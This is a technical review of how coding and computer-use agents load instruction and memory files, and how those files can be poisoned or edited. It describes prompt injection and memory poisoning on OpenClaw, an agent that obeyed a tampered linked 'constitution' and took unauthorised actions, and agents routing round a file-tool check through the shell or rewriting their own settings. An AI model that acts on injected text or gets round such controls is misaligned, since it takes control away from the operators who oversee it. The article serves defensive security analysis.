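# Integrity and Write Protection of Instruction Files in Coding and Computer-Use Agents

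## How coding and computer-use agents load their instructions

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's tools. It can open and edit a software project's files, run commands and read the results, repeating these steps until it finishes a task. A computer-use agent works the same way but may also operate its owner's e-mail, payment services or browser. A language model keeps no memory of its own between sessions, so people write standing instructions in text files with names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The *agent scaffold*, the program that runs the model's commands and stores its files, loads these *instruction files* at the start of each session.

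Most instruction files are stored on the disk where the agent works, so an agent with permission to edit source code can often also edit the instructions for its next session. In computer security, a file has *integrity* if only authorized parties have changed it, and only in permitted ways. How much a loss of integrity matters depends on how the scaffold finds the file, where it places the text in the model's input, and what other text appears next to it.

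For example, a small booking website might have a repository (the folder that holds a software project and its change history) in which the maintainers have written an AGENTS.md file. In it, they ask agents to run the tests before every commit, or recorded change, and to leave the payment code alone. A settings file beside it forbids the command that publishes a new release. The agent has used a notes file in earlier sessions to record how to start the test database. The repository also has one skill, a folder of written instructions with a script, which somebody downloaded from a public collection to produce changelogs. A developer now asks the agent to read a web page about a bug in how the site handles dates, and then fix the bug.

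### From the disk to the model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold compiles a list of messages, each with a role that indicates its *authority*, or how much weight it should have as an instruction. From most to least authority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The finished prompt begins with a system message, the definitions of the tools the model may call, and a set of base instructions. Codex then adds a developer message about the sandbox, which limits where its shell commands may write and what they may reach. If the user's configuration file contains a developer message, Codex adds that too. It then adds a user message with instructions gathered from several sources, a short description of the working folder, and finally the user's request. The gathered instructions include AGENTS.md,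 which the technology site InfoQ (2026) lists among the inputs in its account of Bolin's article. In the booking repository, the maintainers' rules and the developer's request therefore both arrive under the user role.

A server converts the list into one sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens. These form either a reply or a tool call, such as opening a file. If they form a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list again. One user request can take hundreds of these rounds. For the date bug, the scaffold would append the text of the web page, then the module that parses dates, then the output of the tests. The turn ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

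A long session can fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter list that represents it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also compacts long conversations. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the session. An edit to that file can therefore take effect before the session ends. By contrast, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, Hermes Agent's scaffold captures the memory files once, at the start of a session, and neither new notes nor edits to a loaded AGENTS.md reach the system prompt until the next session.

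### Names, places and precedence

Several rival products read AGENTS.md. The Copilot coding agent has read it since August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), and also accepts CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. The code editor Cursor keeps project rules in the .cursor/rules folder and offers AGENTS.md as a simpler alternative. As of June 2026, Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic advised projects that already had an AGENTS.md to import it with one line. Imported files can import others, up to four steps deep, so the text that reaches the model depends on every file in the chain. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a project imports a file from outside the project.

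According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex looks for instruction files first in its own folder in the user's home directory, then in each folder from the project's root down to the one where the session began. It takes at most one file from each folder, and uses AGENTS.override.md instead of AGENTS.md if both are present. Codex joins the files in that order and stops adding them when the total reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, so long files near the root can prevent more specific ones below from being loaded. Claude Code first loads an organisation-wide file that administrators install, then the user's own file, the project's file, and a local file for one person's preferences in that project. It loads files in subfolders later, when the model reads something there.

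Load order alone does not determine which text prevails when instructions conflict. OpenAI states that in Codex, files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the combined prompt. The model still receives both texts, however, and the outcome depends on how it weighs them. Anthropic warns that when two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. No individual setting can exclude the organisation-wide file, yet it comes first, and Anthropic treats the later position as stronger when it ranks project rules above a user's personal rules. By contrast, CoCo Desktop, an agent from the data company Snowflake, puts the project's files before the user's but gives the project's files higher priority, according to Snowflake's *Instruction files*. Cursor ranks a team's rules above the project's, and the project's above the user's.

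Precedence is more reliable when the scaffold doesn't load the lower-priority text. Hermes Agent loads only one type of project file per session, the first it finds in a fixed order that runs from .hermes.md through AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md to .cursorrules. CoCo Desktop skips a user's file if the project has one of the same name. In these cases, an operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its standing instructions) can predict which text takes precedence without guessing how the model will behave.

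### Memory files and skills

OpenClaw is a computer-use agent that runs on its owner's machine with full access to it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files in its working folder, including AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, USER.md for the owner's preferences and current projects, and MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions. On the first turn of a session, the scaffold copies these four files and a few others into the system prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*. MEMORY.md is a *memory file*, where the agent writes notes that later sessions load. Wang and colleagues report that OpenClaw updates its persistent files, including SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, on its own as it learns from interactions.

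Other scaffolds separate human-written files from agent-written ones more clearly. In Claude Code, people write CLAUDE.md, while the model keeps its notes in a separate folder. The folder's index, also named MEMORY.md, loads at every start, up to a limit of 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. In Hermes Agent, people write SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, and the agent maintains MEMORY.md and USER.md. Even the human-written files can contain text the agent wrote. For example, Claude Code has a command that generates a first CLAUDE.md from the project's code, and a user can ask the agent in conversation to add a rule to it.

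Agents load skills differently. Each skill is a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the scaffold gives the model only a list of names, descriptions and file paths, and the model opens a SKILL.md when a task requires it. Wang and colleagues point out that the scripts need more caution than the text, because they run directly on the machine and the model may not have inspected them. If two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the working folder, where the agent's file tools operate, over the one that came with the program.

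### What developers write in these files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot. The median file has 485 words for Claude Code, about 336 for Codex and 535 for Copilot. Two inspectors sorted the contents of a random sample of 332 files into 16 categories, and a third resolved their disagreements. Test procedures appear in 75.9% of the sampled files, implementation details in 70.8% and architecture in 68.1%.

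The security category appears in 14.8% of the files, or about 49. It covers the security of the software under development, so it is weak evidence of how many files set limits on the agent itself. A separate category, for the agent's role and desired behaviour, appears in 24.1%.

The files also change often. Depending on the product, 59% to 67% of them changed in more than one commit. The median gap between changes was about a day for Claude Code and Codex and about three days for Copilot. Most changes add text. Commits to Claude Code files added a median of 57 words, while median deletions were fewer than 15 words for every product. The counts do not separate people's edits from agents' edits. Because the files change so often, freezing them would probably soon interfere with ordinary maintenance.

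### Settings files and prompts on a server

The ban on publishing in the booking repository is in a settings file. The scaffold reads this file and refuses the forbidden command, whatever the model has decided. The sentence about the payment code is in AGENTS.md, so it has an effect only if the model follows it. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code, recommending settings for enforcement and CLAUDE.md for guidance on behaviour. OpenClaw likewise describes the safety rules in its system prompt as advisory and leaves enforcement to tool policy, approvals and sandboxing.

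Many written rules have no counterpart in the settings. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's documented controls. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. A ban on a named command has a matching control, but a ban on putting customer secrets into logs does not, because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. The range is rough, since a language model did most of the labelling and the extraction method found about two thirds of the eligible rules.

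The integrity of a settings file matters at least as much as that of AGENTS.md. OpenClaw stores its configuration outside the agent's working folder. Some instructions are stored on a server instead of the user's disk. Bolin notes that in Codex the server controls the content of the system message, so no local edit can alter it. Codex's base instructions ship with the scaffold, and a user can replace them by naming another file in the configuration. Cursor stores team rules on its own servers and user rule files on the user's machine.

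### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives the system message, AGENTS.md, the agent's notes and the text of any web page it has opened as a single sequence of tokens. Roles and headings mark where each part came from, but these marks are also part of the sequence, and the model has only learned, more or less reliably, to give them weight. A database program, by contrast, can receive a command and its data through separate inputs, so that nothing in the data can act as a command.

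This makes *prompt injection* possible. A prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. The page about the date fault might contain a correct explanation and also a sentence telling coding agents to do something the developer never asked for. The scaffold cannot distinguish that sentence from the rest of the page, so it appends it with everything else. Yan, summarising earlier security research, reports that malicious content can override the instructions given to an application built on a language model, and that tested defences still leave important failures.

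Better training on roles could reduce the problem within one session, since the web page arrives as tool output and AGENTS.md does not. But a role records only how a text arrived, not who first wrote it. If the agent copies a sentence from the page into its notes, the next session loads that sentence as the agent's own memory, and in OpenClaw a sentence in MEMORY.md becomes part of the system prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to this loop, in which the agent writes files that later shape its behaviour. They also tested the effect of such altered files on a live system.

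Suppose the agent in the booking repository fixes the date bug, then writes in its notes that the tests fail unless the machine's clock is set to a certain time zone. The agent may have correctly observed this during the test run, or it may have repeated an unchecked claim from the web page. The settings file forbids publishing but has no rule about writing to instruction files, so the agent could also have put the line in AGENTS.md. Whichever file holds the line, the next session will load it before the developer types anything.

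## What it means for an instruction file to keep its integrity

The integrity of an instruction file involves several properties, and a safeguard for one may do nothing for the others. Suppose the agent in the booking repository did add its line about the time zone to AGENTS.md. One maintainer might object that the file no longer matches what the team wrote. Another might accept the wording but ask where the line came from. A developer who last updated her copy of the repository a month ago has a different problem, because nobody has tampered with her file but it lacks a rule the team added last week.

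### Four properties

*Unchanged content* means that a file matches a reference copy byte for byte. A program can check this without interpreting the text, but the result is only as reliable as the reference copy. If the time-zone line was already in the file when the copy was made, later comparisons won't detect it. Unchanged content is also a stricter requirement than integrity, which allows permitted changes, and maintainers make these often.

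*Authentic source* means the text comes from whoever appears to have written it. Anyone who opens AGENTS.md will assume the maintainers wrote or at least approved it. Once the agent has added its line, that assumption is false, even if the line is true. The same line in the agent's notes would be authentic, because readers expect to find the agent's words there.

*Current version* means that the scaffold loads the latest text the maintainers approved. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine production agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents ran different versions of the same supporting software, and some machines had security measures that others lacked. Copies of an instruction file on different machines can easily diverge in the same way.

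*Authority to instruct* means that the text is entitled to direct this agent on this subject. This depends on more than the wording. "Run the tests before every commit" has authority in the maintainers' AGENTS.md but not on a web page about a date bug, even if the page is unchanged, authentic and up to date. OpenAI uses the same idea in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from the company, developers and users can conflict, so each has an authority level. Instructions with higher authority override those with lower authority (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an outside commentary, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default.

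Because a scaffold assigns roles without knowing who wrote a text, anyone who manages to edit AGENTS.md acquires the maintainers' authority along with it.

An instruction file can fail to be authentic, intact or up to date independently of the other two. If someone secretly restores last month's AGENTS.md, every word in the file is authentic, but the file has lost its integrity because the restoration was an unauthorised change. A developer who still has an old copy has an intact file that is out of date.

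### From an intact file to an action

An agent may also disobey a file that has all four properties. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) measures how well agents follow long company policies in their input. Experts wrote handbooks of 20 to 124 pages for 65 company environments, and the agents worked with 82 tools across six services. The best configuration passed 36.2% of trials under strict grading, and most leading systems passed less than 25%. In some failures, agents let a nearby request override the policy or claimed to have complied when they had not. The pass rate reflects skill as well as obedience, because the 824 grading criteria cover both forbidden actions and required ones, which an agent may lack the skill to perform.

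A rule can also be lost after the agent reads the instruction file and before it decides what to do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) studied what happens to rules when a scaffold compacts a long session into a summary. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on e-mailing people outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. No call was executed, but a program checked whether the resulting tool call would have had the forbidden effect.

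Across seven models and nine tasks, no model broke a rule that was still fully in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, and the two worst models did so in 59%. Models that had never received the rule broke it in 47%. When a separate model judged that the summary had kept the rule, the violation rate was 0%, compared with 38% when the summary had dropped it. Chen also tested whether length alone caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, followed the rule throughout a long uncompacted session, broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and returned to 0% when Chen restored the rule.

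Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by about 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models often respect without being told, such as not deleting a production database. The maintainers' request to leave the payment code alone is also specific to one organisation.

Where the rule sits in the model's input matters too. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved, but they rose by 50 points when it was a standing user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Chen's remedy keeps a copy of the rules outside the summary and reinserts it after each compaction, which brought violations back to 0% in the main tests. A forged message claiming to come from the operator still raised them to 17%, and labelling the rules as the operator's own only reduced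 that to 10%. Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, which should protect similarly against forgetting if the file on disk is still intact.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, uses the term *policy-carriage integrity* to mean that a rule is present when the model decides, forbids everything the original forbade, and still applies to the same people, objects and conditions. A summary that turns "do not edit the payment code" into "be careful with the payment code" fails this test because it keeps the subject of the rule but no longer forbids edits. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent sessions with space artificially limited. Rules in protected positions survived, while some context managers dropped or weakened rules placed in ordinary task history.

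His behavioural test produced no unsafe proposals in 90 trials, so losing a rule need not lead to a violation. Chen's results may differ because Chen chose requests that naturally led to the forbidden action and tightly limited the length of summaries. In both studies the rule is lost from the model's input, so a check of the file on disk would find nothing wrong.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, gives "instruction integrity" yet another meaning. It compares an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and must preserve the code's meaning. An agent translates a user's request into tool calls and should preserve what the user meant. The paper's Instruction Integrity condition requires every action to be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user, and not to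 injected content. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe from an outside source, the recipe's steps count as authorised within that scope.

Instruction Integrity concerns an agent's actions, while the integrity of AGENTS.md concerns the file itself. An agent that obeys a sentence on the web page about the date bug violates Instruction Integrity even though AGENTS.md is unchanged. An outsider might also change a line in AGENTS.md that the agent never needs to follow, which would compromise the file without violating Instruction Integrity.

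Instruction files also fit the definition awkwardly, because the maintainers who wrote AGENTS.md may not be the user of the session. A developer who starts an agent in the repository presumably delegates some trust to its instruction files, but the definition doesn't specify whether that trust extends to a line that appeared overnight. The answer depends on whether the file has kept its integrity. Qu and colleagues judge that a scaffold can enforce their condition strongly if it derives the agent's plan only from trusted user instructions, though the agent then handles tasks poorly when the next step depends on what it reads. Such a scaffold still needs a list of trusted inputs, and if AGENTS.md is on that list, the scaffold will use an altered AGENTS.md to derive the plan.

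Their paper pairs Instruction Integrity with three other conditions. Tool Integrity confines skills and other components to their declared behaviour, and Data Flow Integrity keeps sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations. The remaining condition, Judgment Integrity, is relevant to memory files, which mostly hold statements of fact. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on a request *q* after reading untrusted data *d*. If somebody adds content *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

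*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

A false note about the time zone can change how the agent sets up every later test, even though the note contains no instructions. Qu and colleagues consider this condition the hardest to enforce, because an agent often has to read untrusted material to judge it.

### Who causes a change

Once the maintainers know that AGENTS.md has changed, they still need to know who caused the change to decide what to fix. That may be someone other than whoever typed it.

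An *outsider* can sometimes edit the file without the agent's help. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library, already running as part of a project's build, replaced AGENTS.md, and Codex followed the new text. OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised library. NVIDIA called the assessment fair but pointed out that the library could also redirect the agent.

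An *agent misled by injected text* makes the edit with its own tools and permissions. If the web page about the date bug leads the agent to write a new rule into AGENTS.md, the operating system treats the edit as an ordinary write by a program with permission, so blocking outsiders from the disk would not prevent it.

An *agent acting on its own initiative* can compromise an instruction file without an attacker. It may add a general rule based on a single failed test, or remove a restriction that blocks its task. OpenClaw gives the agent ample opportunity to do this because it lets the agent update its own AGENTS.md.

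An *entitled maintainer* changes the file legitimately, whether by hand or by asking an agent to do it. Even a mistaken change leaves the file's integrity intact if the team's procedures allowed it. For example, a maintainer might harm the project by deleting the rule about the payment code while tidying up.

The text and the account name in the change history can be the same in all of these cases. To tell the cases apart, the maintainers need *provenance*, a record of who wrote the text, from what inputs, and how it got into the file. For the time-zone line, that record would help by showing whether the agent read the claim on the web page or saw it in the test output.

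### Corrections, signatures and links

Whether an instruction file keeps its integrity after an edit depends on what its maintainers allow. Suppose AGENTS.md names a build command that no longer works, and an agent finds the right one and corrects the file. The edit preserves the file's integrity if the maintainers let agents correct commands after a successful build. If only the maintainers may edit AGENTS.md, the edit violates its integrity even though it makes the file more accurate.

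That verdict is reasonable to accept even for a build command, because the same write permission would have let the agent insert a wrong command just as confidently, and comparing the new file with the old one shows only that the text differs. A maintainer can resolve the matter by checking the new command and approving it. This is *endorsement*, a deliberate act by which an entitled party raises a text to a higher level of trust. The example also shows that "current" means most recently approved, not accurate, since the latest version the maintainers had approved contained the broken command.

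A file with a valid digital signature can still be harmful. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a file and that others can check. It is good evidence that the content hasn't changed since the key holder signed it. But the key holder may have written something harmful or overlooked it, perhaps because it consisted of characters that the screen didn't show. If a stranger signed the changelog skill, the signature gives them no authority over the booking project. If the maintainers followed all their procedures and signed a harmful AGENTS.md, the file has integrity in the formal sense but is still dangerous. An old version's signature also stays valid after the maintainers replace the text, so the old version can still pass the check.

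Links are harder, because it is unclear whether a linked document counts as part of the file. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) reports a case in which a researcher persuaded Ash, an OpenClaw agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for running a chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document online. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. After a reminder to consult the constitution, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server, sent unauthorised e-mails and shared the document with other agents.

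After Ash saved the link, a byte-for-byte check of the memory file would have found no change, even though the text directing the agent had changed. Ash followed the link as a source of rules, so it gave everything on the page the same weight as its own memory, including text written after the link was saved. Ash's owner had approved none of the page's contents, so this also falls outside the delegation that Qu and colleagues allow.

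Integrity has to cover the instruction file and any other text the agent will treat as instructions because of it. If the file links to an outside document, the maintainers could copy an approved version into the repository or have the agent treat the linked page as data rather than instructions. Files that a CLAUDE.md imports need the same care.

The case shows that this kind of takeover can happen, but not how often. It comes from a two-week exploratory study in which twenty researchers probed agents that had very broad permissions. In the same study, a researcher tried a cruder approach, disguising messages as system commands, and an agent refused all of the more than 14 variations.

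### How altered files change what an agent does

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of altered files more systematically. They connected one live OpenClaw installation to e-mail, a payment service in test mode and the local disk, and ran it with four models. Their 12 scenarios involved either leaking private data or doing something irreversible, such as issuing refunds or deleting e-mails. Each model faced 88 cases, 12 with unaltered files and 76 with some form of poisoned state, and the results are averages over five runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Refusing, asking a question or stalling counted as a defence.

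With unaltered files, the agents took the harmful action in an average of 24.6% of cases. Poisoning the agent's knowledge (MEMORY.md or the current conversation) raised this to 74.4%, poisoning its skills to 68.3%, and poisoning its identity files (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md) to 64.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, yet its rate rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%. In one scenario, a false note in MEMORY.md described batch refunds as an established habit, and the agent issued them when it would otherwise have asked for confirmation.

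Such an attack succeeds only if the agent accepts the change and then acts on it in a later session. Wang and colleagues measured these two steps separately. To test the second, they put the altered text directly into the files.

| Model | MEMORY.md: accepted the change | MEMORY.md: acted on it | Identity files: accepted the change | Identity files: acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
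| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 100.0% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

The acceptance rates apply when somebody talks the agent into making the change. The rates for acting on the change apply no matter who made it, including an outsider who edits the file directly. These latter rates are high for every model, so an operator can't count on the model to recognise a bad instruction once it is in a trusted file.

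The contrast was sharper for skills. Opus 4.6 acted on harmful text in a skill's description in only 3.3% of cases, but attacks in the skill's script succeeded every time. This supports the warning that scripts need more caution than text.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Security researchers experienced in attacking OpenClaw wrote the cases by hand for this one platform and made them plausible in context, so the cases show what a capable attacker can achieve more than what an average user will encounter. The test program also delivered its prompts over Telegram, one of the channels owners use to talk to OpenClaw. An agent might be more suspicious of the same request on a web page, so the acceptance rates may not carry over to injected text. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues poisoned each kind of state separately, and an attacker who combined them might do better. The increase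 over the baseline is stronger evidence than any single percentage because it appeared in every model and for every kind of state.

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model, by adding safety text to the files it reads. Adding safety facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible, reduced the average attack success rate across the three kinds of poisoning from 87.7% to 49.6%. Adding principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on external systems, reduced it only to 59.9%. A skill with a checklist to work through before any consequential action worked best. It reduced the success rate to 17.5% for attacks through the agent's knowledge and 9.2% for attacks through its identity files, but attacks through other skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time because their scripts ran without passing through the checklist. The checklist also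 had to be loaded at the start of each session. When it was only installed, the agent did not open it on its own, and most attacks still succeeded.

All of these defences are text in the same workspace as the poisoned files, and they depend on the model giving the protective text more weight than the harmful text. An attacker who can alter AGENTS.md could presumably also delete its safety principles. Wang and colleagues also tested an instruction to seek approval before changing the files, but this instruction blocked useful updates almost as often as harmful ones.

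## Asking an agent not to edit a file, and preventing it

The maintainers of the booking repository could respond to the time-zone line by writing "Do not edit this file" in AGENTS.md or by forbidding writes to AGENTS.md in the settings file. Both are meant to prevent edits, but they take effect at different points.

The sentence is an *advisory rule*, which works only if the model follows it. The settings entry is an *enforced rule*, like the project's existing ban on publishing. The scaffold checks each requested edit against a list of patterns before carrying it out, and refuses any edit that matches one.

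In Claude Code, the list has three kinds of entry. A "deny" entry blocks a matching action, an "ask" entry stops for the user's approval, and an "allow" entry lets the action through without a prompt. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks them in that order, so a deny entry overrides an allow entry. Maintainers who need a condition that patterns can't express can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs at a set point in the session. A hook can inspect nearly every tool call and return a decision on it.

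### Anderson's three criteria

Computer security has had a test for such checks since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write their own programs. It asked a panel how to stop legitimate users from reaching data above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's answer, the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study, Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

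Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts this idea into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that somebody can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

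Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. However, programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the security mechanism would not have met the requirements, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

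The sentence "Do not edit this file" meets none of the requirements. The model can request an edit despite the instruction, and Chen's experiments showed that compaction can remove a rule from the input, so nothing ensures that the rule is applied. Injected text enters the same input and can include arguments against the instruction. The instruction's effect also depends on a neural network that nobody can analyse completely. A hundred sessions in which the agent left the file alone would not prove that it always will. Anderson similarly argued that if a team hired to break into a computer fails, the system's security is still unknown.

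*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criteria to a range of agent defences and also concludes that rules in a system prompt meet none of them. It rates training a model to rank instructions by authority as partly meeting the criterion of being hard to bypass, and as meeting neither of the other two.

The settings entry can do better. The scaffold applies it to every tool call that its pattern covers, but it is tamper-proof only if the agent can't rewrite the settings file. The comparison is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it runs inside the Claude Code program, and Anderson would probably have asked how much of that program also has to be correct. Li and colleagues judge that hooks meet the first two requirements and partly meet the third, while a sandbox around the whole agent can meet all three.

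### How many written rules have a matching control

A settings entry can express the ban on editing AGENTS.md because the ban names one action and one file. Few of the rules in Yan's 481 CLAUDE.md files had a matching control, and the number depends on how a match is defined. A program extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classed 870 of them as security rules, meaning that a violation could, for example, expose data or bypass a required approval. The model then looked for a documented Claude Code control that could apply each rule without added code. A match had to cover the whole rule, including any condition on the action and who had to approve it.

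The language model found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's answers. One used a loose standard, counting a control as a match if it could at least target the command, path or domain in the rule, and this gave an estimate of 14.3%. Under the strictest standard, after the practitioners had resolved their disagreements, the estimate was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%), which Yan treats as the main result.

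The two practitioners had agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related, so the spread comes mostly from the definition of a match. The language model counted too many rules as matches. It tended to base its answer on a command or path that a pattern could block, without accounting for the rest of the sentence.

Two rules from the files show how the strict standard works. A deny entry completely covers "Do not run rails credentials", which names a command that gives access to a web application's stored secrets. "Never commit secrets or tokens" depends on what a commit contains, but Claude Code's patterns match only commands and paths. Blocking all commits would satisfy the rule but also stop the agent from doing its job, so Yan doesn't count that as a match.

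A team could add a program that scans each commit for text that looks like a password or key. The language model classified about half of the 870 rules as ones that added code could check, although nobody verified that part of its labelling. Many rules without a built-in control may therefore be enforceable with some work.

A path pattern can express the rule "Do not edit AGENTS.md", but not "Correct a command in AGENTS.md only after the build succeeds", because the pattern has no access to the build result. Maintainers who want the second rule would have to block every edit to the file, approve each one by hand, or allow them all.

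Developers cannot tell from the file or the scaffold which rules are backed by a control, and the wording of the rules helps little. The language model matched 23% of the rules that began with "never" to a control and 19% of those that began with "do not", and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Yan recommends that scaffolds show beside each rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advisory.

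The percentages come from a sample that is not random, because GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Most of the rules came from recent projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. In a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the language model found matches for 25.1% of the rules. The word search also missed rules phrased as plain statements. A practitioner who read 50 files in full found 95 security rules, and the search had found 63 (66.3%) of them. The missed rules may have matching controls more or less often than the others.

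Yan counted documented controls, whether or not a project had enabled them. Some projects may also enforce their rules outside Claude Code, for instance with automatic tests on every commit.

### A check in one tool does not bind the others

A documented control may also cover less than it appears to. Li and colleagues listed 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current coding agents. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, 14 had one that behaved differently, and 65 had none. The other 26 were "degraded", meaning that the function existed but its protection relied on the model's obedience or on a check that the agent could bypass by another route. Li and colleagues consider this the most dangerous category because the system looks protected.

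Read-only configuration is among the 65. Li and colleagues based most of these verdicts on documentation, source code and argument, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. Their experiments on 25 of the mechanisms changed two verdicts from "missing" to "degraded".

Two of the experiments are directly relevant to instruction files. Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in isolated containers, all connected to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. They tested each agent's default mode, an "edits" mode that approves file edits in advance, and a "bypass" mode that skips approval. In some runs a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the scaffold would block regardless of the model's decisions. In other runs the model issued the calls itself, with five runs for each combination.

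In one experiment, the agents were asked to write a harmless marker file outside their working folder. In the other, they were asked to write to their own project and user settings files.

| Agent | How it limits writes outside the working folder | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode | Modes in which it wrote its own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompt in default and edits modes | Wrote the file | Wrote the file | Bypass |
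| Codex CLI | Operating-system sandbox in default and edits modes | Wrote the file | Wrote the file | Bypass |
| Gemini CLI | Path check inside the file tool | Refused | Wrote the file | Bypass and edits |

In bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool still refused the outside write, but its shell wrote to the same place. When the model made the decisions, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. The task called for the file, and the model used another available tool to finish it. An agent can therefore get around a check that exists in only one tool simply by persisting with its task. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, since five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

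The settings results were the same in all five runs of each combination in the table. They show that the agents could write the files, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the scaffolds would apply the changed settings. The Claude Code result agrees with Anthropic's documentation, which warns that bypass mode skips the prompts for writes to sensitive folders such as .claude. Administrators can disable that mode in settings that users can't override. If they leave it available, an agent running in that mode can edit the project's settings file and remove any ban stored there.

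Guidance from the University of Vermont describes the same weakness in Claude Code. The agent can write to the disk through its built-in file tools or through the shell and every program it starts, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. The test runner, the package manager and the build scripts can still change AGENTS.md even if the maintainers forbid the file tool from editing it. Under Anderson's second requirement, all of those programs would become part of the security apparatus, and no small project could analyse them. NVIDIA's malicious library replaced AGENTS.md this way, while running as part of a build.

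A reliable check therefore has to apply to the file, or to the agent's process and everything that process starts. An operating system can enforce such a check. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox limits apply to all the commands Claude Code runs as well as to its file tools.

### Why a sentence cannot protect its own file

Putting "Do not edit this file" in AGENTS.md raises a further problem, because the rule is part of what it is supposed to protect. The argument against relying on it can be set out in steps:

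1. A sentence in AGENTS.md affects writes to the disk only by influencing which tool calls the model makes.
2. Other text in the model's input, including text from outsiders, also influences those calls.
3. For some inputs, the model will therefore ask to edit AGENTS.md despite the sentence.
4. If no enforced rule covers the edit, the scaffold makes it.
5. The edit can delete or weaken the sentence, and later sessions load the changed file.
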